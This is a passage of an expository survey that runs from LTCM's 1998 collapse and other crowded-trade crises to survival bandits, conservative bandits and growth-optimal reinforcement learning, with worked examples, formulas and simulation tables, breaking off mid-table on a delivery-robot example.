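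In August, the fund lost $1.8 billion, or 44% of its capital, which fell from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion. The loss was almost nine monthly standard deviations. At the end of the month, the fund still held more than $125 billion in assets. The Working Group divided these assets by the January capital of $4.8 billion to get a leverage ratio of more than 25. Dividing them by the remaining capital gives a ratio of about 54, so a further 1.8% fall in the value of the assets would have wiped out the fund's capital.

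On September 2, Meriwether told investors that the fund had lost 52% since January and invited them to put in more money, because the wider gaps offered better trades than ever. He was right about at least one trade. Royal Dutch and Shell shares were claims on fixed proportions of the same group's income, but Royal Dutch shares traded at a premium of around 8% in 1997. LTCM bet that the premium would shrink, but it rose above 17% during the crisis and did not disappear until 2001. A fund able to hold the position until then would have made a good profit.

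LTCM could not wait, because its letter leaked almost immediately, nobody supplied new capital, and its trading partners demanded more collateral. By September 21 it was at risk of defaulting within two days. On September 23, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund, leaving the previous owners with a share worth about $400 million. LTCM's trading partners had good reason to pay, since the fund had estimated that a default would cost the 17 largest of them between $3 billion and $5 billion.

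The Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought the firms together and hosted their meetings. McDonough (1998), then the bank's president, told Congress in *Statement by William J. McDonough* that no public money was spent, although Feridun writes that the Federal Reserve itself supplied the $3.6 billion. The new owners finished selling LTCM's portfolio in December 1999.

### Competing explanations

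High leverage made small price changes dangerous for LTCM, but it does not explain why those changes happened. LTCM's leverage was about 27 to 1 in early 1998, which was also the average for the five largest US investment banks at the end of that year.

Jorion blames LTCM's reliance on a short price history, and the Working Group also criticises models built only on recent data. A longer history that included the crash of 1987 might have led to larger safety margins, although the partners had traded through that crash and had tested for another one. But no price history could have shown what would happen when LTCM and its imitators all had to sell, because they had built up many of these positions only in the previous few years.

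One LTCM partner told MacKenzie that the correlations between the fund's trades jumped to about 0.7 during the crisis. The Working Group's explanation is that LTCM invested in many countries but made much the same bet in each, that the extra returns on risky and hard-to-sell assets would shrink. A general flight to safety would then have hurt most of the trades at once. MacKenzie accepts that this flight occurred but argues that imitation made the losses much worse.

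Other firms had copied LTCM's methods or found the same trades independently. In July, before the Russian default, the investment bank Salomon Brothers announced that it was closing its US arbitrage desk. It sold the desk's positions quickly, and everyone with similar positions lost money. After the default, other traders who were losing money also sold, which lowered prices further.

To separate this effect from the flight to safety, MacKenzie compared markets in which LTCM had taken different positions. LTCM had sold long-dated options on five major stock indices outside Japan. The volatility implied by the prices of these options rose by 7.1 to 9.5 percentage points between early summer and September, compared with 4.7 points for long-dated options on Japan's Nikkei index, which LTCM had not sold. Swap spreads rose by 40 basis points in Britain and 23 in the United States, where LTCM had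 bet they would fall, but by only 6 in France, where it had bet they would rise. MacKenzie had price data for nine of the 13 major positions, and all nine moved as expected if holders of similar portfolios were selling.

The data came from the fund that LTCM's partners founded afterwards, and the partners have a reason to prefer explanations based on other people's selling. The comparison also uses LTCM's portfolio as a proxy for its imitators' holdings, so it cannot separate their effect from LTCM's. But a flight to safety alone does not easily explain the differences between countries.

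LTCM's size certainly contributed. It held more than 5% of all outstanding contracts in several futures markets, and well over 10% in a few. Even rumours about its holdings could move prices. Hurricane bonds, which insurers use to pass on the risk of storm damage, fell 20% on September 2, although hurricanes had become no more likely and LTCM held a relatively small amount of the bonds.

Collateral mattered most in September. LTCM and its trading partners revalued their contracts regularly, and whoever had lost money handed over collateral. Few trades were taking place, so a wide range of prices was plausible, and banks that feared LTCM would default chose the prices least favourable to it. This cost LTCM about $1 billion on its index options, nearly half of its September losses. Collateral demands do not explain the August losses, because LTCM still had spare cash and unused credit at the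 end of that month.

Some commentators also blamed capital rules based on value-at-risk, which they thought had forced banks to sell as markets became more volatile. In *Fallacies about the effects of market risk management systems* (2002), Jorion replies that most banks held far more capital than the rules required, and that the requirement, which averaged risk over 60 business days, changed too slowly to cause a panic. He also cites an average correlation of only 0.12 between the daily trading results of six US banks. That is weaker evidence, because LTCM's trades had shown correlations just as low until the crisis. His argument does not cover banks' internal limits or nervous managers, which MacKenzie's interviewees blamed for forced sales.

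On the evidence, crowded trades, including LTCM's own, are the best explanation for such large simultaneous losses, while leverage and collateral demands best explain why LTCM could not wait for prices to recover. The attacks of September 11, 2001 caused another flight to safety, but traders estimated that these strategies then had perhaps a tenth as much capital behind them as in 1998. The partners' new fund roughly broke even that month, though it also used less leverage than LTCM had.

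### When selling causes more selling

In *Market Risk with Interdependent Choice*, Morris and Shin (2000) warn that a risk model can be seriously misleading if it ignores how other traders react. Leverage makes these reactions stronger. Suppose a fund holds $100 in assets, backed by $4 of its own capital, and the assets lose 0.5% of their value. Its capital falls to $3.50, so it must sell about $12 of assets to bring its leverage back to 25. A Kelly player also cuts the stake after a loss, but the size of the bet does not affect the coin, whereas the fund's sales can push prices down further.

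If selling the whole portfolio would lower prices by a fraction $k$, selling 12% of it lowers them by about $0.12k$. That causes another loss and further sales. For a small initial fall $x$, the total fall is approximately

$$\frac{x}{1-(L-1)k},$$

provided that $(L-1)k$ is below 1. With a leverage of 25 and $k = 2\%$, a fall of 0.5% becomes one of 0.96%. If $k$ is above about 4.2%, each round of selling is larger than the one before, and the process stops only when the funds fail or someone else buys.

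Imitators count towards $k$ because they sell the same assets at the same time. If all the funds together have a $k$ of 5%, the losses spiral. With a tenth as much money in the trade, $k$ is 0.5%, and the initial fall of 0.5% grows only to 0.57%.

In August 2007, funds that used computer models to pick stocks suffered a similar episode. These funds bought shares their models rated cheap and short-sold an equal value of shares rated expensive, so that market movements would largely cancel out. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) proposes that one or more large portfolios were suddenly sold, perhaps to meet collateral demands on unrelated credit investments. Other funds with similar holdings then lost money and reduced their positions, which added to the losses on August 8 and 9. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% of its value in about a week.

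In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction data and simulated strategies to reconstruct the events. They infer that there was a brief sell-off on August 1 and a longer one on the morning of August 6, and that the traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell began to withdraw on August 8. They describe the details as conjectures. Prices largely recovered on August 10, too late for funds that had already sold.

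The collapse of the XIV note in February 2018 did not depend on an estimated model. Credit Suisse designed XIV to return the opposite of the daily percentage change in an index of VIX futures, so it lost 1% on a day when the index rose 1%. The VIX measures expected stock market volatility. XIV nearly tripled in 2017. To hedge a note worth $V$, the bank needed to be short $V$ of futures. If the futures rose by a fraction $x$, the note's value fell to $V(1-x)$ while the short position grew to $V(1+x)$, so the bank had to buy back $2xV$ of futures by the end of the day. With about $1.9 billion in the note, a 20% rise required purchases of about $760 million.

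On February 5, 2018, the S&P 500 fell about 4% and the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, rose from 17 to 37. XIV was a Credit Suisse note that paid the opposite of the daily return on VIX futures, and its rebalancing required buying futures when their price rose. Several other funds also had to buy, including those that promised twice the futures' daily gain, and this buying drove prices up further. XIV lost about 96% of its value that day, and Credit Suisse closed it under a clause that covered daily losses of 80% or more. XIV's rebalancing rule was public, so anyone could have calculated the purchases in advance.

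### Acting at scale on a learned model

Any program that learns from past data and then acts on a large scale can change the conditions under which it learned, and a small trial may not reveal the problem. Suppose developers test a trading program with a hundredth of the money behind the crowded trade above. Then $k$ is only 0.05%, and an initial fall of 0.5% becomes one of 0.506%, too small a difference to notice. At full scale, the same program would cause a spiral. Repeating the small trial thousands of times would not reveal the danger, because it comes from the size of the position.

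Limiting the size of each copy's position does not solve the problem if many copies of the program run at once. If they learned from the same data and respond to losses in the same way, together they affect the market like one large trader. Even a user with a small position may be unable to get out when the others are also selling.

Crowding can also make a strategy look better before it fails. MacKenzie suggests that imitation probably helped LTCM at first, because other traders bought the same underpriced assets and the price gaps closed faster. A program that updated its estimates during such a period would record quicker profits and smaller fluctuations, so it would increase its leverage if it followed the Kelly formula.

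## Bandit algorithms that can run out of budget

Unlike LTCM's partners, who had years of price data before they placed their trades, an agent facing a multi-armed bandit starts with no data and can gather it only by trying its options, called arms. If pulling an arm can lose money, learning can use up the agent's reserve. Researchers have studied three versions of this problem. In all of them the agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, but they differ in what the budget is and what happens when it runs out.

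### Three kinds of budget

In a budgeted bandit, every pull earns a reward and uses part of a fixed budget, and play ends when the budget is spent. If arm A earns 0.6 points and uses 1 unit per pull, while arm B earns 0.4 points and uses half a unit, a budget of 100 units earns 60 points on A and 80 on B. The agent should therefore look for the arm with the highest reward per unit of budget. Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, trace this model to work by Long Tran-Thanh and colleagues in 2010. The lowest achievable regret grows with the logarithm of the budget, and several algorithms reach it.

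*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) allows several resources, including time, and ends play when any one runs out. A mix of arms may then do much better than any single arm. If a shop has 100 units of each of three ingredients and sells three products that each use one unit of a different ingredient, it can make 100 sales of one product or 300 sales by rotating among all three. One of the paper's algorithms gives each resource a weight, adjusts the weights as the resources run down, and pulls the arm with the highest ratio of reward to weighted resource use, using optimistic estimates of both.

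With $m$ arms, a smallest budget of $B$ and a best achievable total reward of OPT, the algorithm's regret is at most about

$$\sqrt{m \cdot \mathrm{OPT}} + \mathrm{OPT}\sqrt{\frac{m}{B}} ,$$

and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an agent with 4 arms and an OPT of 10,000 loses about 400 points if its smallest budget is 10,000, but about 2,200 if that budget is 100. If the budget is smaller than the number of arms, the bound exceeds OPT and guarantees nothing.

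In both of these models, every pull uses up resources and none restores them. Play normally ends when the budget runs out, and an agent that stops with most of its budget unspent has wasted what is left. Theorists also usually assume that the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, as *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) still does.

Perotto, Bourgais and colleagues (2019) proposed the survival bandit in *Open Problem*. It is much closer to gambler's ruin. Each reward is a gain or loss that changes the budget directly, and the agent plays a fixed number of rounds, $T$, unless its budget reaches zero first. Perotto and colleagues asked how to define regret, whether guarantees for other bandits carry over, and what strategy is best. Riou and colleagues gave the first theoretical answers. In their motivating example, researchers give patients one of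 several medicines, and an ethics committee decides in advance how much net harm will stop the trial.

| Model | Play ends when | Achievable regret |
|---|---|---|
| Budgeted bandit | the agent has spent its budget | grows with the logarithm of the budget |
| Bandit with knapsacks | any resource, including time, runs out | a small share of the total reward if the smallest budget is large |
| Survival bandit | losses bring the budget to zero, or after $T$ rounds | in some cases grows in proportion to $T$ |

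### The price of not knowing the better arm

Suppose an agent starts with 10 units and chooses between two arms, and every pull wins or loses one unit. One arm wins 60% of the time and the other 50%. An agent that knows which is which always pulls the 60% arm, and its ruin probability is $(2/3)^{10}$, or 1.7%.

An agent that doesn't know which arm is better can set aside 5 units for each arm and abandon an arm once its net loss there reaches 5. The agent has a $(2/3)^5$, or 13.2%, chance of ever losing the 5 units set aside for the 60% arm. It is certain to lose the 5 units for the fair arm if it pulls that arm often enough. The agent is ruined only if it loses both sets of 5 units, so its ruin probability is 13.2%.

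Not knowing which arm is favourable raises the agent's probability of ruin from 1.7% to 13.2%. To get back to 1.7%, it would need a budget of 20 units instead of 10, or 100 units if it had ten arms and only one was favourable. Halving the stakes would help as much as doubling the budget, but stakes can't always be halved. A doctor testing a new medicine, for example, has to give it to at least one patient at a time.

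The added risk of ruin from splitting the budget depends on how often the other arm wins. If it wins 55% of the time, the probability of ruin is 4.8%. If it wins 60% of the time, like the first arm, there is no better arm to find, and the probability is 1.7%. If it wins only 40% of the time, the probability rises only to 13.2%, because the bad arm can't lose more than its share of the budget.

This cap is the main benefit of splitting the budget. With the 60% and 50% arms, an agent that chose an arm at random for every pull would win 55% of the time and have a ruin probability of 13.4%, only slightly higher than with the split, although it would earn less. But if the second arm won only 40% of the time, random choice would be a fair game, and ruin would be certain.

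Ruin ends all future reward, so the extra 11.4 percentage points of ruin probability make regret grow linearly with the number of pulls instead of logarithmically. Over a million pulls, the loss is about 23,000 units.

Riou and colleagues prove that for any policy, there are some arms on which another policy earns more by an amount proportional to $T$. For example, always pulling the first arm is unbeatable if that arm is the 60% one, but leads to certain ruin if it is the fair one. Riou and colleagues therefore look for Pareto-optimal policies, for which any rival that does better on some arms must do worse on others.

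### A lower bound on ruin

Let arm $k$ win one unit with probability $p_k$, lose one unit with probability $q_k$, and otherwise leave the budget unchanged. Divide the budget $B$ into shares $B_1, \dots, B_K$, one for each of the $K$ arms. If the agent plays each arm separately with its own share, the probability that it loses all of them is

$$\prod_{k=1}^{K} \min\left(1, \left(\frac{q_k}{p_k}\right)^{B_k}\right).$$

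Riou and colleagues prove that any policy with a lower ruin probability than this on some arms must have a higher one on others. For example, an agent with 10 units could give 9 to the first of our two arms and 1 to the second. Its ruin probability would be 2.6% if the first arm is better, but 66.7% if the second is.

The proof starts with a case in which every arm loses money on average. Any policy then leads to ruin, after losing some part of the budget on each arm. Now suppose some arms are favourable but, through bad luck, produce the same results as losing arms would. The agent sees the same results, so it makes the same choices and is ruined. The chance of such bad luck falls exponentially with the amount lost on each arm, at the rate $\ln(p_k/q_k)$, which is Lundberg's exponent for that arm.

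If the budget $B$ is split equally among the arms, the ruin probability is $e^{-\bar\gamma B}$, where $\bar\gamma$ is the average of the arms' exponents and an arm without an edge counts as zero. An agent that knew the arms could play only the one with the largest exponent, and that exponent would then replace the average in the formula.

EXPLOIT is a family of policies that match the bound. The agent gives each arm a share of the budget and may pull any arm that has not yet lost its share. The order of the pulls doesn't affect the ruin probability, because each arm's results could have been written in advance on a separate list. The agent chooses which list to read from next, but it is ruined only if every list contains enough losses to use up that arm's share. One policy in the family always pulls the arm with the highest total winnings so far. Another, EXPLOIT-UCB, applies the optimistic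 rule for ordinary bandits to the arms that still have part of their share left.

An agent with some prior knowledge can divide its budget unequally. If it is 80% sure that the first of our two arms is the 60% one, the best split is 7 units for that arm and 3 for the other. This lowers its chance of ruin only from 13.2%, the figure for an equal split, to 10.6%.

If rewards can take any value between −1 and 1, the last loss on an arm may exceed what is left of that arm's share of the budget. Riou and colleagues show that EXPLOIT then needs at most $K+1$ extra units of budget to reach their lower bound. They think the bound is too low in this case.

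### Exploring again as the budget grows

EXPLOIT policies keep ruin unlikely but can earn too little, because the agent never returns to an arm that has lost its share of the budget, even with thousands of units in reserve. Suppose the two arms win 60% and 55% of the time. There is an 8.3% chance that the better arm loses its 5 units early and the agent then survives forever on the other, earning half as much per pull.

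Riou and colleagues' solution, EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE, restarts with larger shares whenever the budget passes a multiple of $nB^2$, where $n$ is chosen in advance. With $B = 10$ and $n = 1$, the agent first restarts at 100 units and allows each arm to lose 50. With the 60% and 50% arms, the restarts together add less than 2 in a billion to the chance of ruin. With the 60% and 55% arms, they raise the long-run average reward from 0.182 to 0.190 units per pull, counting ruined runs as zero.

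If $n$ grows with the logarithm of $T$, the policy is also Pareto-optimal for total reward, but the agent must then know in advance how long it will play, $T$. Riou and colleagues conjecture that no policy without this knowledge can be Pareto-optimal, because the safest arm and the best-paying arm may be different.

One of their simulations includes an arm that wins one unit 50% of the time and loses one 40% of the time, for an average gain of 0.10 units per pull, and another that wins 10% of the time and loses 5%, for an average of 0.05. The first gains twice as much on average, but from a budget of 9 units its ruin probability is $0.8^9$, or 13.4%, compared with $0.5^9$, or 0.2%, for the second. This happens because average gain depends on the difference between the chances of winning and losing, while ruin depends on their ratio. If every pull either wins or loses one unit, the arm with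 the highest average gain also has the lowest ruin probability. *Gambler Bandits and the Regret of Being Ruined*, by Perotto, Vakili and colleagues, studies that simpler case.

An agent that knew both arms and had 20,000 pulls should start with the safer one. If it switched to the better-paying arm on reaching 50 units, its total chance of ruin would stay near 0.2%. The switch would come after about 820 pulls, and the delay would reduce its earnings by about 41 units. Pulling the better-paying arm from the start would reduce them by about 270 units on average, because ruin would be more likely. With only 100 pulls, the agent should use the better-paying arm throughout. That arm earns at least 8.7 units on average, even allowing for ruin, while the safer arm earns about 5.

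*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) also examines how the best policy depends on the budget and the time left, and compares that policy with always taking the action that has the highest expected reward. The best policy earned more than this baseline when the budget was small and the horizon short. It earned less over longer horizons because the agent gave up reward to avoid early ruin. With a large budget, the difference disappeared.

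### Survival in simulations

Riou and colleagues compared their algorithms with two standard ones: UCB, the optimistic rule, and Thompson sampling, which pulls each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. The table shows how often each algorithm survived 20,000 pulls with three arms. EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE used $n = 10$. The last column gives the probability of surviving forever, calculated from the product formula with equal shares.

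| Average rewards of the arms | Starting budget | UCB | Thompson sampling | EXPLOIT-UCB | EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE | Product formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.05, −0.20 | 9 | 90% | 70% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 94% |
| 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 9 | 85% | 69% | 91% | 92% | 93% |
| 0.08, 0.04, −0.10 | 30 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 0.04, 0.01, −0.10 | 9 | 43% | 25% | 60% | 48% | 60% |
| 0.01, 0.002, −0.10 | 30 | 32% | 24% | 50% | 44% | 45% |

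Thompson sampling is one of the best algorithms for ordinary bandits, but it had the lowest survival rate in every row. Riou and colleagues attribute this to its random choices. A larger budget solved the problem for the arms in the second and third rows, and Thompson sampling then earned the most. In the last row, the edges are so small that even 30 units gave little protection.

An algorithm can survive more often than another and still earn less. In another test, with arms that averaged 0.10, 0.05 and 0, EXPLOIT-UCB survived 93% of the time and Thompson sampling 82%, but EXPLOIT-UCB had the lower average reward because it often stayed on the worse of the two favourable arms.

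Most of these figures come from only 200 runs, so the small differences between the two EXPLOIT algorithms in the first two rows mean little. The fourth row is harder to explain, because EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE was ruined in 52% of runs, although its ruin probability should in theory be at most about 40%. The version with $n = 100$ should have behaved exactly like EXPLOIT-UCB, because with a budget of 9 it should restart only at 8,100 units, and the best arm in these tests earns about 2,000 units in 20,000 pulls. Yet Riou and colleagues report that it did clearly better. The program they ran may have differed from the published definition, so the case for restarting rests mainly on the theorems.

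In *Simple Modification of the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm by Generalized Weighted Averages*, Manome, Shinohara and Chung (2023) ran a harder test with 8, 32 or 128 arms. One arm won 55% of the time and the others 45%, and the agent started with 10 units per arm. Their algorithm modifies UCB to give the average payoff much more weight than the bonus for rarely tried arms. Over 50,000 pulls, it had the highest survival rate and the highest average budget for every number of arms. Thompson sampling had a low survival rate with 128 arms.

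Manome and colleagues tuned their algorithm on ordinary two-armed bandits and offer no guarantee about ruin. They did not test EXPLOIT, but the product formula gives it an 86.6% chance of survival in all three cases, because the good arm's share is always 10 units. An agent that knew which arm was good and had the 80 units from the 8-arm test would have about a 1 in 9 million chance of ruin.

### An arm known to be safe

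Ruin is much easier to avoid if one arm never loses. Suppose an agent has 10 units and up to 10 arms, and always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. It stops pulling a risky arm as soon as that arm's average falls below zero, and by then it has lost at most one unit on that arm. It can therefore lose at most 9 units on nine risky arms, so it can't be ruined, even if it doesn't know which arm is safe. But it may earn very little if the safe arm pays nothing.

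An agent that knows which arm is safe can use it to build up a budget for exploration. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its usual revenue at any point. The present website is the default arm. If it earns 0.5 per visit on average, the company must earn at least 0.45 per visit overall, so each visit to the default site adds 0.05 to what it can spend on experiments. An untested version might earn nothing, so the company needs nine visits to the default site before it can risk one visit to a new version. If it could lose only 1%, it would need 99 visits.

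The company could save up enough at the start to cover all its exploration. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the regret bound by about 1 / (allowed loss × default reward), which is 20 here. Their better algorithm, Conservative UCB, follows the optimistic rule whenever the agent's savings cover the worst plausible result and pulls the default arm otherwise. The limit on losses then adds regret that grows only with the logarithm of time. A lower bound shows that most of this extra regret is unavoidable.

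The guarantee covers the expected rewards of the arms the agent has pulled, not the money it has received. Bad luck could still push the company's revenue below the limit, even if every decision followed the rule. A company that would fail at that point needs an additional reserve to cover such shortfalls.

*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the expected reward in every round to stay close to that of a known baseline. The agent can't offset a bad trial with earlier gains, so it needs a way to judge an action before trying it. It can do this under the assumption that an action's reward is a linear function of its known features, because results from one action then give information about others.

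In *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem*, Kumar and Kleinberg (2022) let budgets rise as well as fall. They give the agent a null arm, which earns nothing but on average refills every resource. No pull can use more than one unit of any resource, and the agent must pull the null arm whenever a budget is below one unit. The agent can therefore never be ruined, and running low only delays it.

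Even a small starting budget is enough if one of the arms restores the resource. Suppose the agent has a single resource and two arms, one that gives a high reward but drains the resource and another that gives less reward but restores it. If the agent knows the odds, it can aim for a reserve proportional to the logarithm of the number of rounds left, pulling the draining arm when it has more than that and the restoring arm when it has less. The chance of running low falls exponentially as the reserve grows, so the target with a million rounds left need only be twice the target with a thousand left. The target falls towards zero near the end, so little of the resource is left unused. With this strategy, regret stays below a constant however long the agent plays. If the agent has to learn the odds, its regret grows with the logarithm of time.

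These results require an arm, or a mixture of arms, that increases every resource in expectation. Kumar and Kleinberg show that without one, some weighted average of the resources never grows in expectation, whatever the agent does. If that weighted average shrinks in expectation, the agent eventually runs out of some resource, as it does in the original knapsack model.

Riou and colleagues object that most of their intended applications offer no such arm, and that the default arm in conservative bandits raises the same difficulty. In a medical trial, for instance, there may be no treatment known to be safe. An agent may also have a safe arm for one resource but not another. A charging station can refill a delivery robot's battery, for example, but it can't repair the robot after a crash.

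## Reinforcement learning that maximises long-run growth

An agent in a survival bandit wins or loses similar amounts on every pull, however large its budget. If gains and losses are instead proportional to what the agent has, maximising expected return leads it to stake too much. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, using the coin that adds 50% to the money staked or takes away 40%.

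The agent starts with 100 and chooses what fraction $F$ of its wealth to stake on each toss. Its reward is the change in its wealth, so maximising the expected sum of rewards means maximising expected final wealth. The agent does this by staking everything on every toss, although its long-run growth rate peaks at a stake of 25%.

A learning algorithm has to estimate the expected value from a limited number of episodes, so it might not learn this policy. Baumann and colleagues trained a policy for 100,000 episodes using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to a policy in favour of actions that turned out better than expected. They then ran the trained policy 100 times, for 1,000 tosses each, and repeated the experiment with two other rewards.

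| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a learned transformation of wealth | 17,517 | 956,884 |

With the ordinary reward, PPO reached the median wealth that a constant stake of about 69% would produce. It did not learn to stake everything, which would have left a median of about $10^{-21}$. Baumann and colleagues explain that a few training episodes contained very long runs of luck, which made risky stakes look valuable. Over a million runs, the policy's average wealth rose to about 48,000, higher than that of the agent trained on logarithms. The policy was therefore better by the measure it was trained on, but 100 runs were too few to show this.

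The agent trained on logarithms did not find the best stake either. Its results fit a constant stake of about 10%, whereas a constant stake of 25% would have given a median of about 50,000. In some other training runs, the agent got stuck at a stake of zero.

### Learning a transformation from returns

Using the logarithm requires knowing that the coin multiplies wealth. Baumann and colleagues instead estimate an ergodicity transformation, a function of wealth whose changes have the same average over time as over many players, from the agent's own record:

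1. The agent plays one long run and records its wealth $W$ after every toss.
2. The algorithm fits a smooth curve, $v(W)$, to the squared change in wealth at each level of wealth.
3. It constructs a function $h$ with slope $1/\sqrt{v(W)}$.
4. PPO then trains on the changes in $h(W)$ instead of the changes in wealth.

When the agent stakes everything, the squared change averages $(0.5^2 + 0.4^2)W^2/2 = 0.205\,W^2$. The slope of $h$ is then about $2.2/W$, so $h$ is about 2.2 times the logarithm of $W$. The procedure recovers the right transformation, apart from a constant factor that doesn't affect the choice of stake. In the table, the learned transformation performs better than the logarithm it approximates, probably because of luck in training.

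In more complicated tasks, the right transformation may change with the policy. Baumann and colleagues therefore combined their method with REINFORCE, which updates the policy only after a whole episode, and estimated a new transformation after each episode. They tested it on two standard simulations whose physics they changed after training. In one, a robot arm with two links has to reach a target point. When they lengthened one link from 1 to 1.5, ordinary REINFORCE earned close to the minimum reward, while the modified version still succeeded. In the other, cart-pole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. When they doubled the pole's length, the modified version did slightly better than ordinary REINFORCE. Each comparison used five runs.

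The cart-pole result is hard to attribute to the transformation. The agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, so every change in its return is the same size. The procedure should therefore produce a linear transformation, which leaves the rewards as they were. For the same reason, the transformation would not help the delivery robot, which earns the same amount on every direct trip until someone destroys it. The transformation depends only on the rewards collected so far, which contain no sign of a barrier the agent has not yet hit.

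Baumann and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 tutorial that the transformation may need to depend on the agent's state and actions, and that the method needs a record of returns before it can start. In the coin example, that record came from an agent that staked everything on every toss. A simulated agent loses no real money this way, but an agent betting real money would have lost nearly all of it before learning to bet less.

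### Adding a growth term to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, keep the usual objective and add a second term:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\right] + \lambda\, G ,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $G$ the long-run growth rate, and $\lambda$ a weight between 0 and 1. If rewards multiply, the geometric mean of the growth factors estimates $G$. But rewards in most tasks can be negative, and a geometric mean can't handle negative numbers. Sheng and Baumann therefore add up the rewards over a window of $N$ steps, take the $N$-th root of the total's size, and put back its sign. The algorithm combines this number with the ordinary discounted sum for the window and the estimated value of the state that follows. It uses the result to update the value of the action at the start of the window.

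With a window of two steps, a total reward of 100 counts as 10, and 10,000 counts as 100. On the coin, this has a similar effect to using a growth rate, although it isn't one. If the agent starts each two-toss window with the same wealth, the average score is highest at a stake of about 32%, fairly close to the Kelly fraction. The tutorial reports that the method learned a winning strategy for the coin with $\lambda = 1$.

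The root shrinks large losses as much as large gains. A loss of 10,000 counts as only ten times worse than a loss of 100. The agent would also prefer a 50% chance of losing 100 (an average score of −5) to a certain loss of 50 (a score of −7.1). An objective meant to make agents more robust can therefore make them reckless when all their options are bad. A smaller $\lambda$ weakens both this effect and the caution about gains.

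Sheng and Baumann tested the method on cart-pole and on Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. It beat the same algorithm without the growth term at every positive $\lambda$ they tried in Lunar Lander and at most values in cart-pole. Neither task has multiplicative rewards, so the tests do not show that growth explains the improvement. Their theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes ruin. The method works only with a finite set of actions, and users have to tune both $\lambda$ and $N$.

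### Repeating the choice within an episode

Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts*, change the training episodes rather than the reward. In their simpler experiment, a safe action multiplies the agent's wealth by 1.2, while a risky action doubles it or, with probability $p$, halves it. The risky action gives higher expected wealth if $p$ is below 53%, but a higher growth rate only if $p$ is below 37%. Agents that made one choice per episode switched to the safe action near 53%. When agents made several choices per episode and carried their wealth forward, the switch moved towards 37%.

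In a second experiment, the agent chose what fraction of its wealth to stake on a bet that either tripled the stake or left a fifth of it. The program repeated the bet up to 20 times with that fraction and rewarded the agent with its final wealth minus its initial wealth. The learned fractions came closer to the Kelly fraction as the number of repetitions per episode increased.

This is surprising, because repeating the bet increases the advantage of large stakes in expected reward. If the bet wins half the time, staking everything for 20 rounds multiplies expected wealth by about 12,000, while the Kelly stake of 37.5% multiplies it by 58. The agents learned to bet sensibly by failing to maximise the reward they received. Verbruggen and colleagues explain that agents mostly experience typical outcomes. For an agent that stakes everything, more than half of the expected value comes from runs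 with at least 19 wins in 20, which happen about once in 50,000 episodes. They also use a loss function that limits the influence of very large errors, which pulls estimates from the mean towards the median.

The effect may not be reliable. PPO learned to overbet on the coin because of a few extremely lucky episodes, and an agent with more training or better estimates might do the same here. If the method works because agents learn little from rare gains, they could also learn too little from rare disasters.

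### Average reward and exponential objectives

Some algorithms maximise the average reward per step over an infinite horizon. They average the reward at each step over all possible runs before averaging over time, so their objective can differ from the time average of a single run. On the coin, an agent that stakes everything has an expected gain of 5% of its expected wealth at each step. That gain grows forever, so the average-reward objective also favours staking everything. A long horizon alone therefore doesn't prevent overbetting. If the reward is instead the change in the logarithm of wealth, staking 25% of wealth at each step maximises the same objective.

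Average-reward learning does favour the safe route for the delivery robot. That route averages 4 points per time step, while the direct route has a long-run average of zero because someone eventually destroys the robot. But if the safe route also carried a tiny risk of destruction, both averages would be zero, and a robot that lasts 100 trips would score the same as one that lasts a million.

Much of the research on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning uses an exponential objective,

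$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where $R$ is the total reward. A negative $\beta$ makes the agent cautious, a positive one makes it seek risk, and a value near zero gives the ordinary expected return. This choice has a mathematical advantage. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, study dynamic programming, which finds the best action in each state by working backwards from the last step. They prove that among expected utilities of total reward, this method can optimise only linear and exponential ones exactly. With an exponential, the reward already collected multiplies the value of every option by the same factor, so the agent can ignore it. With the logarithm of total reward, past reward affects the choice, and the agent has to treat it as part of its state.

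Discounting complicates exponential objectives because later rewards count for less, so the agent becomes less cautious as time passes. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) notes that research on the discounted case is relatively limited.

Baumann and colleagues calculated that the exponential is also an ergodicity transformation only when returns grow roughly as the logarithm of time, as when a robot arm moves quickly towards its target and then slows down. But the coin's returns grow exponentially. When they tried the exponential objective on the coin, the cautious agents staked nothing, and the risk-seeking ones produced numbers too large for the computer to handle.

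### The delivery robot over a whole deployment

The robot earns 80 points per trip on the safe route and 90 on the direct route, where each trip carries a 1% chance of destruction. Over $n$ trips, the expected total for a robot that always takes the direct route is

$$90\,(0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots + 0.99^n) = 8{,}910\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

| Planned trips | Always safe | Always direct | Chance of surviving the direct route |
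|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 89 | 99% |
| 10 | 800 | 852 | 90% |
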